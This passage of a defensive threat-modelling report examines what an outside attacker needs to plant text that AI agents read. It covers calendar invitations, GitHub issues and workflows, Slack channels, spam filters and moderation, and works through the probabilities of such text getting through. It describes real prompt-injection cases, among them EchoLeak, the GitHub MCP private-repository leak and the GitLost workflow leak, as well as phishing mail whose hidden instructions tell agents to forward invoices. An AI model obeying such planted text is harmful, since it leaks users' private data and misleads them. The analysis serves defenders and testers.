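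The researchers rate 73% of the threats as high to critical risk. Their own list has four critical, two very high, four high, three medium and one low, so 10 of 14, or 71%, are high or above. The published figure would fit 11 of 15, perhaps because the summary table lists video streaming through a calendar invitation and through an email separately. Either percentage is a share of the scenarios the researchers chose and does not measure how often an attack succeeds.

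The way they score likelihood matters more. They rate each attack from 0 to 3 on six factors and take the average:

L = (equipment + expertise + opportunity + knowledge + preparation time + user interaction) / 6

A higher score means an easier attack. The levels given for a typical attack are 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, which average 2.5, just above the 2.4 needed for "very likely". None of the six factors covers the recipient's calendar setting, so an attack would get the same score whether the account accepts everyone's invitations or holds back those from strangers.

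Nassi and colleagues discuss the setting elsewhere and give three reasons why it may not protect people much. They think most users keep the default, which is plausible, but they don't measure it. They also point out that the attacker may be someone the victim knows, such as a spouse, boss or colleague. That danger is real, but such people aren't outsiders in the sense used here, so it doesn't help to estimate what a stranger can do. Finally, Google warns users that the known-senders option might reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts. Nassi and colleagues suspect that this warning deters people from choosing the option, but that is also a guess.

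So their later statement that an attacker needs only the victim's email address is true of calendar invitations only under the open setting. They ran the experiments on their own accounts, for good ethical reasons, and report demonstrations instead of success rates. The study is strong evidence that the assistants would follow instructions in an invitation's title once they had read it, but weaker evidence about how many strangers' invitations would reach a calendar.

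Attackers can still use email, however. Nassi and colleagues also triggered the video call from the subject line of an email, and used another email to extract the subject of a message in the victim's inbox. If Calendar holds back an invitation but the user receives it by email, the same assistant may still be able to read the planted text.

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement for the paper, Google listed broader confirmation requests before sensitive actions, better detection of suspicious links, and classifiers that filter out malicious instructions. It reran the original attacks and variations on them, and reported that the defenses held. Google called the attack scenarios "theoretical", but the researchers had recorded videos of working attacks.

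The changes Google listed take effect after the text has arrived, and lower the chance that the assistant reads it, follows it, or completes the resulting action. None of them affected who could add an event to a calendar, and the default was still "From everyone" in August 2026, a year after the study came out.

Nassi and colleagues also estimate that a package of defenses they propose could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. The package includes stricter separation between the assistant's components and a check that compares the assistant's behavior with and without the outside data. The estimate is not a test of the defenses Google deployed.

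### When an administrator closes an open setting

A single setting can greatly change a stranger's access to a calendar. In March, Brown University announced that it was switching everyone's Google Calendar setting from "From everyone" to "Only if the sender is known" (Grossi, 2026, *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*). Scammers and unsolicited vendors had been placing events on people's calendars, often without sending an email or in ways that got around the university's mail filters.

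Before the switch, a stranger needed only an address to put text in an event title, so the title belonged in the class of delivery to an address. Afterwards, the stranger needed some earlier contact with the recipient, which moved the title to the class that requires a transaction or relationship, even though the software, the field and any assistant that read them stayed the same.

But the new setting didn't cover every account, because Brown let people change it back. Suppose 5% of a university's staff do so (an invented figure). For a stranger who targets one person with the strict setting, P(placed) through the calendar is zero. For a stranger who sends invitations to n randomly chosen staff members, the chance that at least one has the open setting is about 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 64% for 20 people. A setting that is a prerequisite for one account is therefore only friction for the whole institution,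 unless the administrator also stops users from reversing it, which Google's August 2026 change makes possible.

A new calendar setting applies only to future invitations, so an event that a stranger has already planted stays on the calendar. A defender who tightens the setting should therefore search existing calendars for events from unknown senders. A change to the company's default doesn't affect people who have already chosen their own setting, and it can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone else.

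An organization that restricts direct messages from outsiders may still allow channels shared with them. University of Michigan members see a notice that the university has disabled Slack Connect, but the university's *Slack Connect Message* calls that notice misleading. The university restricts direct messages with people in outside workspaces, but administrators can still open a channel with an outside workspace. A stranger therefore can't start a direct conversation through Slack Connect, but a person at a partner organization might still be able to write in a shared channel.

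The claim that strangers can write to Google Calendar is too vague to be true or false unless it gives the date, the invitation settings and what the agent reads. For example, it could specify that in September 2026 a particular company's administrator let only known senders add invitations to calendars, users couldn't change this setting, and the agent read the calendar but not the mailbox. If the agent also read the mailbox, a stranger's invitation could still reach it by email.

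## Accounts, memberships and prior relationships an attacker needs

A threat model that grants the attacker "the ability to post" could mean an account, which may cost a few cents, or an invitation to a private workspace, which may be unobtainable. There are four separate prerequisites:

| Prerequisite | What it costs | Who checks it | How the attacker loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any account | A few minutes, or usually cents from a seller | The platform's sign-up system, often by texting a code | The platform suspends the account |
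| An account with standing (age, reputation, verified purchase) | Time, useful contributions or purchases, or a higher price from a seller | The platform's software, from the account's history | Suspension, which also wipes out the history |
| Membership of a closed group | Getting a person to send an invitation or approve a request | An administrator or an existing member | An administrator removes the member |
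| A relationship with the victim (known sender, customer, supplier, payer) | A reply, a purchase, a payment or a contract | Mail or calendar software, or sales and finance staff | The victim blocks the sender or ends the dealings |

The same purchase can count as standing or as a relationship. If a marketplace marks the attacker's review as a verified purchase, the purchase gives the attacker standing with the marketplace. If the target is an agent that works for the seller, the purchase also counts as a relationship, because the attacker is now the seller's customer.

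### The price of an account

Many platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account. Some businesses keep thousands of SIM cards and receive these codes for a fee, so a buyer can open many accounts without owning many phones. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what these businesses charge for codes from more than 500 platforms.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that, over the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The average was higher in Australia ($3.24) and Japan ($4.93), which the researchers attribute to SIM costs and photo ID rules. Worldwide averages by platform ranged from $0.08 for Meta and Shopify to $1.02 for WhatsApp, with X at $0.10, Amazon at $0.12 and Telegram at $0.89.

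These prices are for a verification, which doesn't always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big provider and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the gap came from the type of SIM, because many platforms now block the cheap virtual numbers that businesses buy in bulk. If a buyer paid the average US price for every attempt, including failures, a working account would cost about $1.24 at the lower success rate and less than $0.29 at the higher one.

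An attacker who needs only one account can open it for free with their own phone. The price matters to someone who expects to lose accounts and replace them. Suppose that an account costs c, lasts for k attempts before the platform suspends it, and that each attempt independently does the intended harm with probability p. The attacker's average spending on accounts per success is then:

c / (k × p)

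If each attempt at the imaginary Company B has a 0.1% chance of success and each account allows ten attempts (both invented figures), an attacker needs about 100 accounts per success. Those would cost about $124 at $1.24 each, or $7,000 if the field accepted only accounts that cost $70. An account requirement alone barely slows down a determined attacker. Expensive accounts can make mass attempts uneconomic if the platform also detects abuse and suspends the accounts.

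### When standing is for sale

Sellers offer accounts with a history. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* lists one site that offers accounts with Amazon's cloud service for $30, $45 or $70, and another that offers Google Ads agency accounts for between £5 and €300 and advertises them for their "high trust". A Chinese-language wholesaler offers TikTok accounts that are new, have a verified identity, or already have a thousand followers. These are asking prices from people who sell to scammers, so they don't show that the accounts work or how long they last.

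An account that an attacker buys may also have the wrong kind of standing. For example, a cloud account with a large computing quota doesn't help someone post a product review that only past buyers can write. Testers should therefore look up the exact condition for posting in a field, such as a minimum account age, a number of earlier posts or a purchase of that item, and estimate the cost of meeting it.

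### Memberships and relationships

Nobody sells membership of a particular company's workspace at a standard price, because a person there has to decide to admit the attacker. The cost is whatever it takes to persuade or deceive that person, and it's better expressed as a probability:

P(placed) = P(gets access) × P(placed, given access)

Some groups that look closed admit almost anyone. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, invites readers of its blog to join a channel on its Discord server. If the server admits anyone who follows the invitation, an agent that reads the channel is reading text from the public. The channel then belongs with the fields that an attacker needs only an account to write to, even though its posts come from "members".

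Some relationships are much easier to establish than others. One earlier exchange with the user may be enough to get an invitation onto a calendar that accepts them only from known senders. An attacker can become a payer by sending a payment, perhaps of one cent, and a customer by buying something, which they may be able to return. Becoming a supplier is probably the hardest, since finance or purchasing staff may check the company before approving it.

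A relationship is also harder to reuse than an account. The same GitHub account can open issues on thousands of projects, but an attacker who has spent a month becoming one company's supplier must start again at the next company. Requiring a relationship therefore protects better against attackers who try many victims with little effort on each than against someone who has chosen one victim and is willing to wait.

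### What a new account can do on GitHub

On GitHub, an issue is a bug report or request posted on a code repository, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code. Anyone with an account can open an issue on most public repositories. Only people with "push access", which GitHub also calls "write access", can change the code directly. "Push access" is clearer here, because anyone who opens an issue can already write the text of that issue.

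In May 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs showed that text in a public GitHub issue could lead an agent to disclose private data. The agent was connected to GitHub through the official GitHub server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving agents tools. According to the firm's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the attacker needed only to post an issue on the victim's public repository, which required a GitHub account but no standing, membership or earlier dealings with the victim.

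The attack also required the owner to have connected the agent to private repositories as well as the public one, and to ask it to look at the open issues. Claude Desktop, the app used, asks users by default to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs argue that many people choose to allow calls permanently and stop watching, which is plausible, but they give no figures.

The agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, copied private information into a pull request on the public repository. The information included the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America. An ordinary account was enough to place the text, but the researchers had set up the repositories themselves, so the case does not show how often a stranger's issue would reach an agent with such broad access.

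### Who can start a workflow or give an agent orders

GitHub also runs workflows, automated jobs that start when something happens in a repository, such as a new pull request. Some workflows now include an agent. By default, GitHub holds the workflows on a first-time contributor's pull request to a public repository until someone with push access approves them. An organization can loosen this rule to cover only first-time contributors who are also new to GitHub, or tighten it to cover everyone outside the organization.

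GitHub warns that under both the default rule and the looser one, a user who has had any change merged into the repository no longer needs approval, so a malicious user could qualify by getting a typo fix accepted. This takes a few minutes of work and some waiting. A maintainer has to accept the fix, but does so by judging the correction rather than the person who submitted it.

GitHub designed this approval rule to stop strangers from wasting computing time, not to protect agents. The rule delays the job but doesn't hide the text of the pull request. Workflows that use the "pull_request_target" trigger run regardless of the approval setting, because GitHub runs them in the context of the project's trusted branch. An agent inside such a workflow could read a newcomer's pull request without anyone's approval.

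GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot, has a stricter check on who can instruct it. An update described in GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) made the agent act on pull request comments only if someone with push access mentions it by name. GitHub's *Application card* for the later "cloud agent" extends this rule to all interactions.

But a maintainer can assign the agent an issue that a stranger wrote. The maintainer passes the permission check, and the stranger's text enters the context window. The check therefore leaves P(placed) unchanged for issues, but it lowers P(read) because the stranger has to wait for a maintainer to start the agent. The agent also has access only to the repository it is working in, which would have prevented the leak between repositories that Invariant Labs demonstrated.

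### Filtering text by its author's standing

A tool can also withhold text written by people without sufficient permissions. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) added an optional "lockdown mode" to its MCP server. In public repositories, the server returns an error if the agent requests an issue whose author lacks push access, and it omits comments by people without that access. With lockdown mode on, the issue in the 2025 demonstration would still have appeared on the website, but the agent wouldn't have received it.

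GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature for running agents inside workflows, uses a finer scale called integrity filtering. It grades each item by its author's relationship to the repository and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. The last column of the table shows what a stranger would need for each grade, under GitHub's definitions.

| Level | What qualifies | What a stranger would need |
|---|---|---|
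| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them | A maintainer who merges the stranger's change |
| Approved | Items by owners, members and collaborators, and by users the project lists as trusted | A place on the project, or a maintainer who labels the item as approved |
| Unapproved | Items by contributors and first-time contributors | A contribution |
| None | Items by users with no history | An account |
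| Blocked | Items by users the project has blocked | (The agent never sees these) |

On public repositories, the default filter shows the agent only items at "approved" or above. The typo fix that satisfies the workflow rule is less useful here, because it makes its author a contributor, whose later issues count as "unapproved" and are filtered out. But the merged pull request itself moves to the highest level, even though a stranger wrote it. The maintainer who merges a small correction may not consider who or what will later read its description.

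The filter can't protect an agent whose job is to read what strangers write, such as one that sorts incoming bug reports. GitHub lists issue sorting and spam detection among the safe reasons to switch lockdown mode off, as long as the workflow has other controls. The maintenance workflow in GitHub's *Example* lowers the filter to "unapproved" so that the agent can read issues from contributors and first-time contributors. A benchmark that lets a stranger write in an issue is therefore realistic for a sorting agent, but less so for a code-review agent on the default setting.

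In private repositories, GitHub treats every item as approved and applies no filter by default. A stranger can't post there, so the default makes sense as long as nobody copies outside text in. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a private issue, GitHub treats the customer's words as if the employee had written them.

### When a permission check fails

Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which lets projects run Claude inside workflows, was supposed to respond only to people with push or administrator access. According to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk*, its permission check trusted automated accounts regardless of their permissions. Anyone who could act through such an account could get past the check.

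The Hacker News (2026) reported that an attacker could then take over a vulnerable public repository by opening a single issue. Anthropic's own repository for the tool used the same workflow, so an attacker could have altered the tool and reached the projects that depend on it. A researcher known as RyotaK reported the flaw in January, and Anthropic fixed the central part within four days. Anthropic rated the problems 7.8 out of 10 for severity.

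Unlike most of the cases here, this one is linked to real attacks. RyotaK reports in *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026) that attackers had already exploited variants of the configuration mistakes before the article came out. We can't tell from this how many attempts failed. In this case, a broken permission check reduced the requirement from push access to something anyone could set up, so testers should try to get past a check before they record it as a prerequisite.

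GitHub Agentic Workflows had a similar case in July. The security firm Noma Labs showed that an issue posted in a public repository could lead the agent to read a private repository and publish what it found, an attack the firm named GitLost. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes the attacker as "unauthenticated", but posting an issue requires a GitHub account. The description is accurate only if it means that the attacker had no login at the victim's organization.

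Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to a misconfigured workflow, while The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports the researchers' view that no code change can fix it. Both could be right. There may be no way to stop a model from sometimes following instructions in a stranger's issue, but the people who configure the workflow decide whether the agent can also open private repositories.

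### The Slack AI disclosure of 2024

An older case that looks similar required much more access. In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor disclosed a weakness in Slack AI, an assistant that answers questions using a company's Slack messages. An attacker who posted in a public channel could get the assistant to reveal something the victim had stored in a private channel, such as a password-like key for another service. The victim had to ask the assistant a relevant question and then click a link in its answer.

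A public Slack channel, unlike a public GitHub repository, is open only to members of its workspace. In PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, the attacker was the only member of the channel that held the planted text. The victim didn't need to join the channel or know it existed, because the assistant searched all public channels.

Slack (2024) described the attacker as someone "with an existing account in the same Slack workspace". On August 19, Slack told PromptArmor that the evidence was insufficient and that members were meant to be able to search public channels. Slack was right about the search feature but didn't address the leak from the private channel. It released a patch on August 20, the day PromptArmor published, and said it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data.

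PromptArmor also argued that the attacker might not need to be in Slack. Slack AI had started using uploaded files in its answers on August 14, so the attacker might instead need an employee to download an outside document containing the planted text and upload it to Slack. The firm had finished its tests before that change and didn't try this route.

### Is a member still an outsider?

SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* called the Slack attacker an insider, which seems right because this attacker started with a login at the victim's organization. The GitHub attacker was an outsider, because anyone can open a GitHub account without the victim's approval.

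If anyone can get a login by signing up or buying something, without a decision by the victim's staff, a person who has one is still an outsider who has met a prerequisite. A shop's customers, for example, aren't insiders just because they have logins on its website. If an employee had to invite or approve the person, they have access that a stranger lacks.

A guest in a private workspace fails this test because someone invited them. However, guests may have much less access than employees. If a guest can post in only one channel, the agent can read the planted text only if it searches that channel. A tester should therefore repeat the random-string check from a guest account rather than assume that a result for employees also holds for guests.

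Contractors are not outsiders either, even if they are not on the payroll, but software may classify them as such. GitHub suggests adding contractors to a workflow's list of trusted users, because the platform would otherwise treat them as ordinary contributors. A contractor left off the list could have permission to enter the company's offices and still have less standing with the agent than a new employee. A contractor on the list may keep trusted status after their contract ends, until an administrator removes them.

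A customer in a shared channel is the hardest case to classify. The customer logs in through their own company's workspace and can write in the shared channel but can't see the supplier's other channels. If the supplier opens a channel to everyone who buys a product, a stranger can get in by buying it, so the field belongs in the class that requires a transaction. If staff choose which customers get a channel, the customer has special access to that channel but remains an outsider everywhere else, including in other fields that the same agent reads.

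Someone with a stolen account starts as an outsider and then writes as an insider. For a stranger, P(gets access) is the chance of stealing the account. For example, if that chance is 1% and anyone with the account can post freely, P(placed) is 1%, while a test that begins with the account already in the attacker's hands sets it to 100%. Both figures can be useful, but only the first describes a stranger. (Stolen accounts are also one of the reasons some people give for testing the worst case.)

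Defenses based on an account's standing work badly when the account is stolen, because they can't tell who is using it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will still label the attacker's comments "approved". Chang and colleagues think defending against attacks by insiders still requires a classifier that judges the text itself.

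A platform can require a second check when an account does something unusual. In July, GitHub (2026) began holding suspicious workflow runs on public repositories, after attackers used stolen credentials to add malicious workflows to projects. A collaborator with push access has to approve the held runs in a logged-in web session. A thief with only a stolen access token probably can't give that approval, but one who controls the maintainer's web session might be able to. The measure doesn't cover comments, so text posted from the stolen account would still reach an agent that trusts the account's owner.

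## Spam filters and content moderation

An outsider who has the address or account they need must still get the text past incidental barriers. These are controls meant to stop something else, such as bulk mail, fraud, abuse or vandalism, that may also stop planted text. Examples include the spam filter for an agent that reads mail and the volunteer who reverts vandalism for an agent that reads a public wiki.

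A classifier trained to detect prompt injection is a dedicated barrier. It checks whether the text tries to instruct a model, so the wording matters most. A spam filter relies heavily on the sender, the links and any resemblance to known spam, so it might deliver planted text from one sender and block the same text from another. A defender who has tested only the classifier therefore knows little about the spam filter. Both usually act as friction and lower P(survives).

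### What a mail filter weighs

Mail filters first check whether a message really comes from the domain it names. Three standards cover this:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain publishes.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires SPF or DKIM to succeed for a domain that matches the visible "From" address. It also lets the domain's owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

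SPF, DKIM and DMARC together make it harder to forge a bank's email address. They don't assess what the sender is asking for, and a stranger who writes from their own address passes all three.

The table compares the main signals with what a filter would see in one ordinary-looking message from a stranger to one employee.

| Signal | What the filter looks for | One ordinary message |
|---|---|---|
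| Authentication | A forged or unauthorized domain | Passes |
| Sender reputation | A domain or server with a record of abuse | No bad record, though a very new domain may count against the sender |
| Volume | Similar messages to many people | Nothing to compare it with |
| Links and attachments | Known malicious sites and files | Often none |
| Complaints | Earlier recipients who marked the sender as spam | None yet |
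| Content | Wording typical of spam or fraud | Depends on what the message asks for |

A filter could still treat first-time senders as suspicious, but a company that blocked them all would lose new customers. Checking links is more likely to help, because if the attack sends stolen data to a website, the planted text may have to include that site's address, which the filter can inspect. Packt's *Microsoft Defender for Office 365* makes the general point that an email can be authenticated, contain no malware and pass reputation checks, and still lead to a successful attack.

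These signals work well against bulk mail. Microsoft (2026) describes a phishing campaign that sent up to 2.37 million messages a day in February, using invisible characters to break up words such as "funding". More than 99% of the messages triggered layers of Microsoft's filter that didn't depend on spotting those characters, including checks on sender reputation, link reputation and authentication. Most of the mail went through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service whose good reputation may have made the messages harder to filter. ActiveCampaign also moderates the messages its customers send, so this mail faced incidental barriers both when it was sent and when it was received.

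But the 99% figure doesn't measure detection of prompt injection, because Microsoft found no instructions to an AI assistant in the messages it sampled. It is also a share of messages, so the largest senders dominate it. On February 9, Microsoft's search for these characters matched more than 1.3 million messages, most of them from a cluster of about 150 domains. If a filter had stopped all of those but missed the only ten individually written emails, which are the kind relevant here, it would still have caught more than 99.99% of the total.

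Administrators sometimes create overrides, which let mail from a familiar service skip some checks and can weaken a filter further. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), which covers July to September, reports that malicious messages imitating the domains of familiar business services exposed the risks of such overrides. Two companies with the same filter could therefore have quite different values of P(survives).

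Whether an agent can read a suspicious message also depends on where the filter puts it. A message the server rejects never enters the account, and one in quarantine stays out of the mailbox unless somebody releases it. A message in the junk folder is still in the mailbox. People rarely look there, but an agent's search tool might, so a tester should check whether it does.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security found in January 2025, is the best-known case of planted text getting past a barrier built to stop it. Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who has no login at the victim's organization and can't query Copilot, but can email an employee. One email was enough to make Copilot retrieve internal information and send it to a server the attacker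 controlled.

Microsoft had a classifier for this kind of attack, but it missed the email, which resembled ordinary business correspondence. The attack also had to defeat separate controls on what Copilot could put in its answers and where the user's software could send requests. All three safeguards failed, but a stronger version of any one might have stopped the attack.

EchoLeak provides no evidence about spam filters. Reddy and Gujral assume that the organization has ordinary email security and that the message arrives anyway, because it contains only text and no malware. This is reasonable given the signals in the table, but it sets the chance of passing the spam filter to one.

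Microsoft scored the weakness (CVE-2025-32711) at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores are based on the attacker needing no privileges and no action by the user, so the difference comes from other parts of the score. "No action" here means that the employee didn't have to click or open anything, but they still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

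Microsoft fixed the hosted service in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and customers didn't have to do anything. It reported no known exploitation against customers.

Shadowleak, another weakness from the same year, required similar access. An email could lead ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, when connected to Gmail, to send out private data from the inbox. The request carrying the data came from the assistant's own servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's company's monitoring of its computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* treats Shadowleak as a research finding with no public victims, but an attack that leaves so little trace could have victims who don't know about it.

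Microsoft has since added Prompt Injection Protection to the more expensive Plan 2 of Defender for Office 365. It checks messages for prompt injection before they reach the mailbox. It is on by default and quarantines the messages it detects as "high confidence phish", according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026). The public preview began in July 2026. Microsoft's notice to administrators (2026) moved general availability from early September to early October.

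According to the same notice, Defender records a separate detection label for these messages. A tester can use the label to tell whether the dedicated classifier or an ordinary phishing check stopped the text, which the phishing verdict alone wouldn't show.

Copilot can read any shared mailbox that the user has permission to open, and many of these, such as sales or support addresses, accept mail from anyone. A company that protects only its employees' personal mailboxes could leave its most public addresses with weaker protection. Office 365 IT Pros recommend licensing such shared mailboxes for Plan 2.

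### Injection text in real phishing mail

Attackers do put text for language models in real phishing emails, but most of it seems to be aimed at AI security tools rather than AI agents. Scholten and Filar (2026) report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injection attacks their company, the email security firm Sublime Security, had seen in real mail tried to make these tools judge a malicious message harmless. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email from September 2025 that posed as a Booking.com invoice and contained hidden instructions for a model to classify it as benign.

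An attacker can aim a prompt injection at the spam filter itself. A filter that uses a language model may read the message on arrival, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for an employee to ask an assistant about it. If the attack succeeded, an ordinary phishing email would reach a person, which is harmful but wouldn't give the attacker control of an agent with tools.

Some of these messages may contain no instruction at all. In one of Sublime Security's examples, the attacker copied text from a real newsletter into a phishing email to increase the share of innocent content the filter would process. This is closer to an old spamming trick than to prompt injection as defined here, so a count that includes it will overstate the number of planted instructions. Sublime's filter caught the message through other signals, including brand impersonation, urgent language, suspicious links and a first-time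 sender. Luke Wescott, who works on detection at Sublime, told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases of hidden innocuous text in one week, but hadn't seen the tactic work.

Two reports from October 2026 describe emails aimed at the recipient's own assistant. The first came from Barracuda, another email security company, whose *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the newer message, which carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for any assistant that summarized the inbox. The instructions could lead the assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent.

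This message had a good chance of getting past an incidental barrier. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it through reputation checks, and it had a trusted spam score. The "From" and "To" addresses were the same mailbox, so it looked like internal mail. Mascellino doesn't specify whether the attacker had taken over that mailbox or forged its address. If the attacker had taken it over, sending the message required much more than the recipient's email address.

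An attacker can also gain a good reputation by using someone else's account without permission. ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations*, summarizing Barracuda research from August 2026, reports that traditional security systems missed a set of malicious emails because they came from legitimate, properly authenticated accounts.

Sublime observed the second case on October 22. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoices for about $88,000 that impersonated a cybersecurity company. Most went to financial controllers, with messages that appeared to come from their organizations' founders or chief executives. The emails contained hidden instructions for any agent reading them to forward the message, with the invoice attached, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the target organization.

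The action may have been more dangerous because it was modest. A company that stops its agent from emailing unknown outsiders could still let it forward an invoice to the finance department, where staff might assume a colleague had already checked it.

When Sublime tried the message on several models, some didn't show the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary, and others recognized the attack and advised the user to report it. The campaign shows that criminals are now writing instructions for agents that can act on mail, but Trent doesn't report any case in which a victim's agent forwarded the invoice.

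Sublime detected the campaign partly from the hidden instruction and unusual characters, which suggested prompt injection. It also used signals that would have looked suspicious even in an email with no text for an agent, including the request for money from an untrusted sender, the signs of impersonation and the invented reply chain. Both October emails combined planted text with conventional fraud, which gave ordinary filters more to detect than planted text alone would have.

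### Why caught mail gives no pass rate

Filtering companies mostly report the mail they caught. If N injection emails arrive and a filter catches a share c of them, the company can count

caught = c × N

but the pass rate is 1 − c, and the count alone can't determine it. Touil (2026), in *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks*, reports Microsoft's statement that Defender caught almost 10,000 injection attempts in that time. If c were 90%, about 1,100 others would have got through. If c were 10%, about 90,000 would have. The published number is equally consistent with both.

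Ten thousand injection emails in four weeks is about 360 a day, while the phishing campaign with the invisible characters reached more than two million messages in a day. Even if Defender missed nine out of ten, injection emails would be rare compared with ordinary phishing.

Selection by filters affects how attacks are described as well as how many are counted. Filters are most likely to catch messages with conspicuous features, such as hidden text, a fake invoice or a forged reply chain, so these features will be common in published examples. Messages without them may be rarer, or filters may miss them more often. EchoLeak's email was inconspicuous, and it became known through researchers rather than a filter.

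Companies learn about some of the messages their filters miss when recipients complain. This feedback is probably weaker for prompt injection, because someone who may report a fake invoice has no obvious reason to report a dull message containing an instruction for their assistant. Barracuda's October message is a partial exception to the selection problem, because a filter had already given it a trusted score. It shows that such a message can pass, but not how often this happens.

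New detectors also change what companies report. On October 21, the day before it observed the invoice campaign, Sublime Security announced a product for stopping email prompt injection, according to its news page. Microsoft's count also came after it released a detector. Both companies were therefore looking harder for attacks than before, which may explain some of the apparent rise. They also sell defenses against these attacks, which gives them a reason to publicize each case.

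CMOtech UK's *AI fuels rise in phishing attacks, Barracuda finds* (2026) reports Barracuda's analysis of 3.1 billion emails from January 2026, one in three of which was malicious, spam or otherwise unwanted. Barracuda's October report on prompt injection gave no comparable total and did not say how widespread the campaign was. Darktrace, another security company, put the number of confirmed victims of prompt injection at only a handful as of May in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026). Since Darktrace has a commercial interest in the threat, that low number deserves some weight, although victims may not notice an attack of this kind.

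A controlled test would avoid the selection problem by sending a known number of messages through a working filter and counting how many arrive. The closest evidence here comes from the security firm Permiso, which found in tests within enterprise environments that text an attacker had added to an email could change Copilot's summary and make it display a convincing but false security alert. These tests show what the assistant does after it reads a message, but they don't measure what share of messages gets past the filter. Neither do EchoLeak or the vendors' reports.

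A company can run a small version of the missing test on its own mailboxes. The tester sends ordinary business messages from an outside account, along with copies that add a harmless instruction to an assistant, and uses the random-string check to see which reach the agent. If the filter stops both versions equally, it is reacting to the sender or the format, but if it stops only the copies with the added instruction, it is reacting to that instruction.

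A small sample can be informative. If all 60 messages of one kind arrive, the filter probably stops fewer than 5% of such messages, because the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is about 3/n when an event never occurs in n independent trials. But the filter may treat 60 similar messages as bulk mail and stop some that it would have delivered if they were sent singly. The result also applies only to that sender, that kind of message and that company's settings.

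### Reviews, forum posts and wiki edits

Moderators of public sites look for different things than mail filters do. Review sites try to remove fake or paid reviews, forums remove advertising and abuse, and wiki editors revert vandalism and unsupported claims. Automated checks often use an account's age, posting rate and links, much as mail filters use reputation and volume. A single plausible review from an account with a normal history shows few of the signs these checks use. A human moderator who read a visible instruction to an AI system would find it odd.

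Some sites hold a post until a moderator or an automated check approves it. Like a mail filter, this either lets the text through or keeps it from appearing. Many sites publish first and remove bad posts later. On those sites, planted text can do harm if an agent reads it before somebody takes it down, even if the moderators eventually remove every bad post.

Suppose that the text stays up for a time T and that agents retrieve it at random moments, λ times per day on average. The chance that at least one agent reads it before removal is

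P(read before removal) = 1 − e^(−λT)

For text that starts out public, the chance that an agent reads it before moderators remove it replaces the separate factors P(survives) and P(read, given survives), because survival depends on when the agent looks. If an agent retrieves the text once a day on average, that chance is about 4% when moderators remove the text after an hour, 63% after a day, and more than 99% after a week.

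The formula doesn't fit an agent that starts work whenever a new post appears. An agent that sorts incoming bug reports, for example, may read a new report within seconds. Moderators who remove the report ten minutes later protect later visitors to the page, but not the agent.

Removal times also vary greatly, and an average or median can hide this. In an example with invented figures, a forum's moderators remove 90% of bad posts after ten minutes, while the other 10% stay up for a month because nobody notices them. Based on the median removal time of ten minutes, an agent that visits once a day would have a 0.7% chance of reading a given bad post. The actual chance, averaged over all bad posts, is about 10.6%, nearly all of it from the posts the moderators missed.

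A site's published removal time could have the same selection problem as a vendor's count of caught mail, since posts that are still up have no removal time and may be missing from the statistics. The removed posts may also be mostly insults and advertising, which people notice and report. An inconspicuous instruction in a long product review could stay up much longer.

To estimate the risk, a defender would need the distribution of removal times for similar planted text on the kinds of pages the agent reads. The number of editors watching a page may range from many, for a popular encyclopedia article, to none, for an obscure page or an abandoned forum. Evidence from email can't supply these removal times, because a mail filter usually acts before anyone reads the message.

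Deleting a post may not delete its copies. A forum may already have emailed the text to its subscribers, a search engine may have stored it, and a wiki usually keeps old versions in the page's history. An agent can read the planted text in one of these copies after moderators have removed it from the page, so a defender who finds such a post should also search the mailboxes and stored data that the agent can read.

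## Length limits, format rules and sanitization

Text that gets past a filter or a moderator must also fit the field and survive the software that stores and retrieves it. A field has a maximum length and accepts only certain characters or one type of value, such as a date. Software may also strip, convert or shorten the text between the database and the context window.

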